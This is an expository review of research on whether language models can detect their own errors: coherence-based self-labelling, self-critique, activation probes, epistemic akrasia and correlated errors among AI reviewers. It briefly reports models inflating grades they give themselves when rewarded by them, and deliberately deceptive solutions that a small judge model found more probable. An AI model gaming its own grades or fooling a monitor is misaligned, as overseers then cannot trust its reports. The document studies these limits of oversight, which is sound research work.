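ICM fails when the model doesn't already have the concept. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because checking for coherence could not reveal the judge's private taste. Removing the logical part of the score made little difference on the misconceptions, but on the helpfulness task the program then nearly always gave every claim the same label. In another test, random mistakes did more harm than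 ICM's own mistakes at the same overall accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own idea of what is correct. If so, the model is least likely to question the errors that ICM makes.

### What a model finds most coherent

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

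coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. The best set can differ from the best individual answers. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is a likelier choice for burgers at 35%, and ketchup for chips, also at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair. Similarly, an assistant might favour 1991 when it answers one question about the watch, and 1989 when it has to find the likeliest answers to thirty connected questions. Coherence could thus make it doubt a date without any new document.

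They prove that a guarantee on this approach's accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the right answers. The information about what is true therefore comes from the original training, and the search for coherence only extracts it. The guarantee is for the worst case, and they haven't compared the approach directly with its alternatives.

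An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that coherence can expose mistakes a judge would otherwise miss. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems, and wrong ones that it was told to make convincing. A tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters found the deceptive solutions more probable when it judged them directly. The researchers then measured how much more probable the solutions to about five related problems were together than separately, and the honest ones scored higher. A false step in one solution apparently fits badly with the others. However, the small maths models described earlier gave solutions that followed one coherent false rule about as much probability as correct ones. Qiu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that making answers plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful.

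Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might settle on a conspiracy theory. They reply that the training text contradicts most conspiracy theories, which makes them less coherent for the model. This is a good answer for conspiracy theories, but it relies on the text being mostly right. If every document gives 1991, the search for coherence will favour 1991 too. Their historical example has the same weakness. They say that ideologies have usually been found to be mistaken through conflict with new observations, so something from outside contradicted them.

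Later tests show that these methods can easily find something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues gave several of them political statements that varied separately in accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method sorted them more by leaning than by accuracy. On maths problems, telling the model that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about maths. The team tested a substitute for ICM that needs less computation, on fairly small models, so the full method may do better. But in real use nobody would have the right answers, so such failures could go unnoticed.

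*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people from different countries and other groups would answer opinion questions. On one international survey, it was as accurate as using examples with real answers (71.7% against 71.2%). Less coherent labels of equal accuracy did worse. The method helped a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. These results are good evidence that coherence can recover a point of view. They also show that one model can produce many coherent points of view. These conflict where people in different countries disagree, so coherence alone can't determine which is right.

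A contradiction between the launch date and the exam story doesn't show which of them is wrong. A program like ICM would keep whichever the model could predict better, which after ten documents would almost certainly be 1991. Without the exam story, there would be no contradiction to find, and the assistant could answer a thousand connected questions about the watch consistently and still have the wrong year.

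## Self-critique and when a model should heed it

A user can also ask the assistant to look for mistakes in its last answer about the watch. This is self-critique, a model's review of its own answer with no outside feedback. The model answers a question, reviews its answer when prompted, and then answers again with the review in its context. The only new input is the request to look again, so any doubt has to come from knowledge the model already had but didn't use the first time.

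Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can recognise a wrong answer wouldn't give the right one to begin with. The best reply is that checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one.

### When checking is easier than answering

Satisfiability puzzles are a good example of a task where an answer is easier to check than to find. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver has to make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. Twenty letters have more than a million combinations, but anyone can check a proposed solution by reading down the list. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models solve such puzzles and then revise their answers. Accuracy rose for all five, including from 35% to 65% for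 Mistral Large and from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

Self-critique did more damage where answers were harder to check. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right at first, so it abandoned 38% of its right answers. The types of problem that two other models rated as easier to check tended to gain more from revision (a correlation of 0.65). In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, so it wasn't judging which clues were bad, and its score fell.

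Checking the launch year of a watch is about as hard as producing it, because to verify 1991 the assistant has to try again to recall when the watch came out. Self-critique can help more if the assistant calculated the year, or if it also remembers the exam story.

### Gains that came from the answer key

Several early papers reported that models improved greatly by criticising themselves. Huang and colleagues found that some of these experiments had used the right answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model never had the chance to change an answer that was already right. With this help, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Without it, one round of self-critique lowered the score to 38.1%. GPT-4's score on school maths problems also fell, from 95.5 to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after a second.

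Other gains from self-correction came from an incomplete first prompt. In one writing task, the request for feedback described the requirements more fully than the original instructions did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

They concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suggested that asking a model to review a good answer can push it away from that answer, particularly when the wrong options look relevant. These were 2023 models, and later ones often do gain from revision. But the experiments still show that a fair test has to withhold the answer key, start from a good prompt and count the right answers that revision turns wrong.

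### How good a second thought has to be

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change for 29 open models. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the fraction of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

gain = (1 − a) × r − a × h

This is positive only if r / h is greater than a / (1 − a). The more accurate a model already is, the more selective it has to be about changing its answers. The table gives both ratios, calculated from Zhang's counts, for four models, two on yes-or-no reading questions and two on school maths.

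| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed (r) | Right answers spoiled (h) | r / h | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |

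Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, although it was the worst at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It had few right answers to lose on the second attempt. Its first score is also suspiciously low for school maths, so the second attempt may mainly have given it room to work the problems out.

The larger Llama had the opposite problem. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always fixes it, so r / h is also the factor by which a change multiplies the odds that the first answer was wrong. This model's factor was 6.4, which makes its changes quite informative. But only 11% of its first answers were wrong, so even after that increase, 57% of the answers it changed had been right. A user would have done better to look up the answer whenever the model changed it than to accept the new one.

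Unconditional revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions and 10 of 28 on maths. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers with five different instructions to revise, and average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral instruction. With more forceful instructions to switch, models spoiled more answers than they fixed.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revisions, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the classifier. But on a test of causal reasoning, revision raised another Qwen model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show whether every classifier was tested on questions kept out of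 its training.

### Overlooking one's own mistakes

A model can fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same sentence appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. If it corrects the user but not itself, it must have had the knowledge. The measure is

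blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is its own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, meaning its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

Tsui traces this to the examples developers use to teach models to hold a conversation, which are mostly polished answers. Half or more of the examples in the ordinary collections contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while examples written by reasoning models typically contained dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without training. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5%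 of its planted errors, and from 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait". With reasoning switched on, it recovered from 89.4%. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models to check and correct their work.

The 64.5% figure doesn't show how often in ordinary use models overlook errors they could fix, because few models would write something like 1 + 1 = 3 on their own. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. The main tests also always start from an error, so they can't show how many right answers a model would abandon if every answer ended in "Wait".

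Other experiments support the idea that models go easy on themselves. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The cause could be a shared gap in knowledge or a familiar style. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B succeeded in 44.1% of attempts to judge another model's flawed reasoning and 17.3% of attempts to judge its own. That comparison is weaker because its own errors may have been harder to spot. (Using a different model as the critic avoids some of this, but only if the two make different mistakes.)

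A model can also become more confident in an answer, without any new evidence, because it sees the answer as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then choose again with its first choice either shown or hidden. When the choice was hidden, the model sometimes switched, and its final confidence closely matched its initial confidence. When the choice was shown and the model received no advice against it, it never switched, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. In an easier task, the model changed most of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted as its own, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown.

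Although the same model could hold to an answer too firmly when nobody objected, it overreacted to criticism. When it couldn't see its own first choice and was told that another model disagreed, it changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Unless its initial confidence was above 77%, it tended to defer even to an adviser described as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss.

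### Doubt that nobody requested

Reasoning models often write "wait" and recheck their work without being told to. This spontaneous doubt could be much more informative than requested doubt because it could appear more often where something is wrong. When a system requests a review of every answer, the request carries no information about whether a particular answer is right.

Self-critique seems most useful before the model has settled on an answer. *FoE* (2026) found that 67.1% of reasoning models' responses to errors in their first solution were true corrections, and most of the others only looked like corrections. In later solutions, false corrections and refusals to correct were more common than true corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that the text after the first complete answer made up 17 to 48% of their output but raised accuracy by only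 1.4 to 3.5 points. Most of these later reflections confirmed the answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even poorer record. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five failed answers, all by correcting the formatting. QwQ's checks fixed none and spoiled three right answers. Both are older models, but *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) gives a reason why longer reasoning might not help more. The researchers asked a model for an immediate answer, then asked the same question again and had it reason in full. When the immediate answer was wrong, the full reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer.

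Agents that can test their work do much better. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents started a check after 99.5% of their complete solutions, so starting one is hardly evidence that a solution is wrong. The result is much stronger evidence, because when a check indicated an error, there was one 92.7% of the time. The agents missed many other errors and repaired only about half of those they found, but their accuracy still rose by an average of 25 points between the first solution and the last. Much of this success probably comes from the outside feedback they get by running programs and reading the output, and an assistant with ten documents about a watch has no equivalent test to run.

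### Signals inside the model

A model's activations may contain more information about its mistakes than its self-critique does. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on activations at the exact words of an answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B on trivia questions, a probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.74 at best. The gap was wider on maths problems, at 0.92 against 0.60.

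The team also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The model had some knowledge of the right answer that rarely affected what it wrote.

Such probes rarely did better than token probability when trained on one task and tested on another. They were also much better at recognising questions on which the model's answers varied (an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90) than questions on which it kept repeating one error (0.59 to 0.67). A probe would be most valuable for repeated errors, because resampling can't detect them.

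Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied how a model can reject an answer it has just chosen. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always picking the most likely token, then judged each answer and tried again. Token probability alone can't explain a rejection, because the answer was the model's top choice by that measure. The researchers compare the process to human memory. People may fail to recall a name and suggest a wrong one, but recognise the mistake when they hear it.

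Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so a rejection multiplied the odds of an error by about 16, well above the factor of 3.1 required at its first-attempt accuracy of 75.5%. The second attempt raised accuracy only to 79.2%, partly because a new answer was right just 28 to 40% of the time.

Token probability did not help predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Gemma's stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.74. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before Gemma was asked to judge it, reached 0.96. The probe also weakly predicted which new answers would be right (0.61), while stated confidence and token probability did not.

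### What the probes detect

Predicting whether a model will reject an answer is different from predicting whether the answer is wrong. The two are easy to confuse because a model's opinion of an answer usually matches whether the answer is right. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) therefore looks at right answers that a model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones, while a probe that detects the model's own opinion should do the reverse.

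Lu tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about film casts. The simplest probe subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, without using the models' opinions. When Lu built it on one subject and tested it on the other, it tended to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87. Although researchers had labelled the answers by correctness, the probe mostly detected whether the model approved of its answer when applied to a new subject.

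This doesn't contradict the advantage Orgad and colleagues measured, since they used trained classifiers and tested them on all kinds of answers, not just the conflicting ones. Lu's cases are deliberately unusual, and a more complex probe might detect something that a difference of averages misses. But a probe that mostly reproduces the model's judgment can't serve as an independent check on it.

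Models also have limited access to their own activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. The most capable models detected the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and Lindsey concluded that failures of introspection were still the norm. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same records, but only on simple tasks. Newer models may be better at introspection, but a model's report about its reasoning can still leave out information that affects its answers.

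### Keeping a conclusion that one judges unjustified

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), Eno Agolli, a philosopher at the City University of New York, argues that this gap changes what a model should do with its own criticism. In the paper's example, an agent examines some software and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. A reviewer with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually faulty, but doesn't identify a mistake. This time the warning is wrong. The agent accepts that its conclusion is probably unjustified, yet goes on believing it. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one has no justification for it.

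The warning is higher-order evidence, like the altitude that gives Aisha a reason to doubt her fuel calculation. Philosophers give three main answers to the conflict it creates:

- David Christensen, Sophie Horowitz and others hold that the warning defeats the original justification, so the agent should give up its conclusion.
- Michael Titelbaum also thinks the combination is irrational, but argues that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. If the warning is misleading, the agent should give up its negative judgement and keep the conclusion.
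- Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks both attitudes can be justified, as in Aisha's case.

A ban on believing a claim while judging it unjustified therefore doesn't settle whether to give up the claim or the judgment. A developer who programs an agent to withdraw whatever it judges unjustified, a rule Agolli calls a veto, has taken a side in this dispute.

Lasonen-Aarnio herself gives a good practical argument for the veto. Reliable warnings are usually right, so a habit of ignoring them leads to more mistakes than a habit of obeying them. A habit of ignoring only the misleading ones would be ideal, but she doubts that people can normally have it, since they would need to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. Agolli replies that an AI agent might manage it, because the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion could use an internal signal that isn't available to the agent's self-assessment.

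### A thousand warnings

In Agolli's invented example, an agent receives 1,000 warnings, 900 accurate and 100 misleading. A conclusion is well-founded if the reasoning behind it was sound. The agent scores 1 for keeping a well-founded conclusion, −1 for keeping an ill-founded one, and 0 for giving up either kind.

An agent that always defers to the warning keeps no conclusions and scores 0, while one that always keeps its conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800. Without further information, always deferring is better.

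Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 well-founded ones and 45 ill-founded ones and scores +50. The signal multiplies the odds that a conclusion is well-founded by 19. Those odds start at 1 to 9, so a signal is worth following if it multiplies them by more than 9. A signal present in 70% of the well-founded cases and 10% of the ill-founded ones multiplies the odds by only 7. Following it would score 70 − 90 = −20, so deferring would be better.

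The agent can't use the signal when it assesses itself, but it has a separate cue, such as the result of an imperfect check on the reasoning. The 1,000 cases divide as follows.

| | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Share well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and cue | 38 | 1 | 97% |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 | 56% |
| Cue only | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| Neither | 3 | 836 | 0.4% |

The self-assessment approves the 60 conclusions that have the cue, because 40 of them are well-founded. It rejects the other 940, because only 60 of them are. It is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But a veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that have the signal and lack the cue. Discarding them removes 57 well-founded conclusions and 44 that are not, which lowers the score from 50 to 37.

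So a self-assessment that is right 92% of the time can be wrong about most of the conclusions it overrules. This is the most useful part of Agolli's argument, and it doesn't depend on whether machines have beliefs. A developer deciding whether a critic should be able to withdraw answers has to measure its accuracy on the answers it would withdraw, because its overall accuracy can be very misleading.

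The self-assessment is still useful for deciding which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions, scored the same way, and loses 0.2 points for each one it verifies first. It should verify the 101 conclusions that its self-assessment disputes, because 44 of them are bad, but not the 39 that it approves, because 38 of those are good. The agent's total score for keeping and reporting is 100 if it reports everything it keeps without checking, and 123.8 if it verifies the disputed conclusions first. The agent therefore does best if it keeps a disputed conclusion, admits that it judges it unjustified, and checks it before telling anyone else. The larger Llama's second thoughts were also informative enough to justify a check but not a change of answer.

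### Why agreement is a poor goal

A developer might instead train an agent so that its conclusions and its self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that the agent could achieve this by abandoning good conclusions or by learning to approve whatever it already believes. In one experiment that Agolli cites, models rewarded according to the grades they gave themselves raised those grades without becoming more accurate.

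The conflict alone doesn't show whether the conclusions or the self-assessment needs correcting. A second agent could receive the same 1,000 warnings and keep 140 conclusions, of which only 45 are well-founded. If both agents' self-assessments reject everything, both show the same amount of conflict. But a veto would lower the first agent's score from 50 to 0 and raise the second's from −50 to 0. Someone therefore has to check how often the kept conclusions are well-founded before deciding whether to apply the veto.

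Agolli says that no existing system is known to fit the example. Studies of internal signals have measured whether answers are correct, but the argument needs a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Nobody has shown that such a signal still affects which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning without showing up in its self-assessment. The invented signal also has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the Mistral probe on trivia, and it would have to work this well among conclusions that a reliable critic has already flagged. Lu's results add another difficulty, because a signal that follows the model's own opinion would rarely support a conclusion that the model rejects.

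The distinction between sound reasoning and a correct answer matters especially when the inputs are wrong. By Agolli's definition, the assistant's belief in the date 1991 is well-founded, because only its inputs were at fault. A perfect signal of sound reasoning would therefore lead it to keep the false date. The example avoids this problem by assuming all the well-founded conclusions are true. If bad inputs had made 30 of the 95 good conclusions false, the agent would keep 65 true conclusions and 75 false ones. Its accuracy score would be −10, and it would have done better by obeying every warning.

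## How often reviewers make the same mistakes

A model that reviews its own work tends to miss what it missed the first time. Developers therefore often use the judgement of people or other models, called supervisors, to train, grade or check a model. Several supervisors seem safer than one because each can catch mistakes that the others miss, but the benefit is smaller the more often they miss the same ones.

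### A blind spot that extra reviewers can't remove

Suppose an assistant has made 1,000 mistakes and three reviewers check them all. Any reviewer who notices a mistake can stop it. On 960 of the mistakes, each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing nothing, independently of the others. All three overlook the remaining 40, perhaps because they learned the same wrong launch years from the same web pages. The expected number of mistakes that get past everyone is

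960 × 0.1³ + 40 = 0.96 + 40 ≈ 41

A second reviewer would cut the number of errors that get through from 136 to about 50. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could remove only about 10 more, and even a hundred of them would leave 40.

Testing the reviewers one at a time doesn't reveal how many mistakes all three miss. Each would overlook 13.6% of the mistakes, and someone who assumed they erred independently would expect only about 2.5 of the 1,000 (1,000 × 0.136³) to get past all three.

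A common way to measure the loss is to count effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes give no information about another's, and 1 if they always err on the same items. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance of their error by n, but correlated scores cancel less of each other's error. Effective votes are the number of independent reviewers whose average would be just as noisy. Nine judges with r = 0.44 count as 9 / 4.52, or about two. As n grows, the total approaches 1/r, so no number of such judges is worth more than about 2.3 votes.

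In the example with the blind spot, r is about 0.26 and the three reviewers count as roughly two. Two independent reviewers with the same error rate would let only about 18 mistakes through, compared with 41 in the example. Effective votes are a good measure of the noise in an average, but they can greatly underestimate how many errors every reviewer misses.

### Why pairwise overlap isn't enough

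Two panels can have the same error rates and correlations and still fail in different ways. In this invented example, each panel has three reviewers who check 1,000 mistakes.

| Mistakes overlooked by | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | 100 | 100 |
| Each pair of reviewers | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 20 | 0 |
| At least two of the three | 20 | 60 |

In panel A, every pair overlooks the same 20 mistakes, while in panel B each pair overlooks a different 20. If any reviewer can stop a mistake, panel B catches them all and panel A lets 20 through. If the majority decides, panel A lets through a third as many mistakes as panel B. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) reach a similar conclusion about real AI judges and recommend using examples with trusted answers to choose the voting method. Their ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21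 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlation can't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. That rate limits the accuracy of any system that picks one of their answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the model that seems most suitable. If all the models are wrong on 5% of questions, the system can't exceed 95% accuracy.

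Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same question. All 67 failed 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed the same problems predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (3.0 to 8.1%) is above the prediction. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, the rate was 12.7%.

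A majority of models can choose the wrong answer even when at least one model has the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Of the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option, so the mistaken answer often had the most votes.

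### What researchers have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey, comparing more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a harder set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

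Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The practical consequences were clearer when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A judge that answers 1991 for the watch's release year will mark 1991 as right and 1989 as wrong. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

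Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very good models will agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if, when wrong, they chose randomly among the wrong options. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that models give to all the options, not just their final choices. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

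*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When the models instead chose the better of two replies, the correlation was 0.44 and their votes were equivalent to two independent ones.

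If the nine judges had made errors independently at the same rates, their vote should have been right on about 94% of the sentence pairs. It was right on 72.0%, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. With independent errors, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Using only one judge from each family didn't help. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Reasoning had a similar effect in Althoubi's experiments, where it made a single model's wrong answers more alike.

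Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which suggests that people's errors are more varied. But this comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer, so a misconception shared by nearly all of the hundred labellers would have counted as correct.

### Accuracy or independence

A developer who wants fewer shared errors can look for a more accurate second reviewer or a more independent one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the two effects. If two reviewers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

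both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent reviewers would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two of the reviewers in the blind-spot example, the formula gives 1.8% + 3.1%, or about 5%, which matches the 50 mistakes in a thousand that both miss.

The team applied this to 15 open models on five sets of claims. Replacing the models' written verdicts with probes on their activations reduced the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy, as the first term fell from 9.3% to 5.4% while the second fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, shared errors rose slightly.

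These results favour accuracy over variety, but perhaps only for reviewers who make many mistakes. The first term shrinks with the square of the error rate, and the second shrinks much more slowly. If two reviewers each accept 25% of false claims and r is 0.3, correlation accounts for about half of their shared errors. If they each accept 2%, it accounts for about 94%, so independence should matter more as reviewers improve.

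Gorbett and colleagues also extended the negation check to pairs of models. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they share an error. Counting such cases gives a minimum number of shared errors.

The minimum can be far too low. On three of the sets, 8 to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2 to 11% false. The unproven errors included cases where both models accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one.

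### Hard questions or a common cause

Reviewers can get the same questions wrong without influencing one another or having learned the same falsehood. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and two reviewers are each wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each half. Each reviewer is then wrong on 30% of all the questions, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.30, only because both do worse on the hard half.

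To correct for this, researchers use item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. In the version that Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used,

P(model j is right on question i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains after fitting these numbers needs another explanation.

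Often, very little correlation between models' errors remains after adjusting for question difficulty. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, examined records of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median similarity on Goel and colleagues' measure was 0.498, and the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. These are different statistics, and only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. But Jo and colleagues found the same pattern in two other collections, where correlations shrank greatly or became slightly negative. In a test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small remaining dependence of 0.068 between model families.

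The weakness of this correction is that it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the collection has learned that the watch came out in 1991, the correction will treat the launch year as a hard question, even though anyone with a Casio catalogue from 1989 could answer it easily. Jo and colleagues also treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as difficult to reject, which can again hide a shared misconception in the difficulty estimates.

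Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with programs whose similarity they controlled. They trained 40 programs of one type, called random forests, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed only these programs, the errors looked unrelated. The correlation appeared when they added other types of program, which got different cases wrong. OpenAI's models likewise looked independent until the analysis included models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. They conclude that we can't tell from the existing data which explanation is right.

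An outside measure of difficulty would avoid the circularity. Kohli used disagreement among the human labellers, which explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, or 13.5% with a finer division. But human disagreement may miss much of what makes a question hard for a model. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on maths and reasoning and best on questions about images, while 18 models showed the reverse order. The people and models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable.

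If a question is merely hard, models should give various wrong answers, but if they share a misconception, they should tend to give the same one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, each with nine wrong options, that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models that chose a question's most popular wrong option was spread fairly evenly from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. Some of these questions therefore seem to be merely hard, while others seem to involve a common misconception.

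When reviewers all give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the official answer may be the mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, reports that a check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions. Removing them changed the average error by only 5.3%, so bad keys weren't the main cause of the errors. The study couldn't separate the other possible causes, which were features of the questions and knowledge acquired from similar text.

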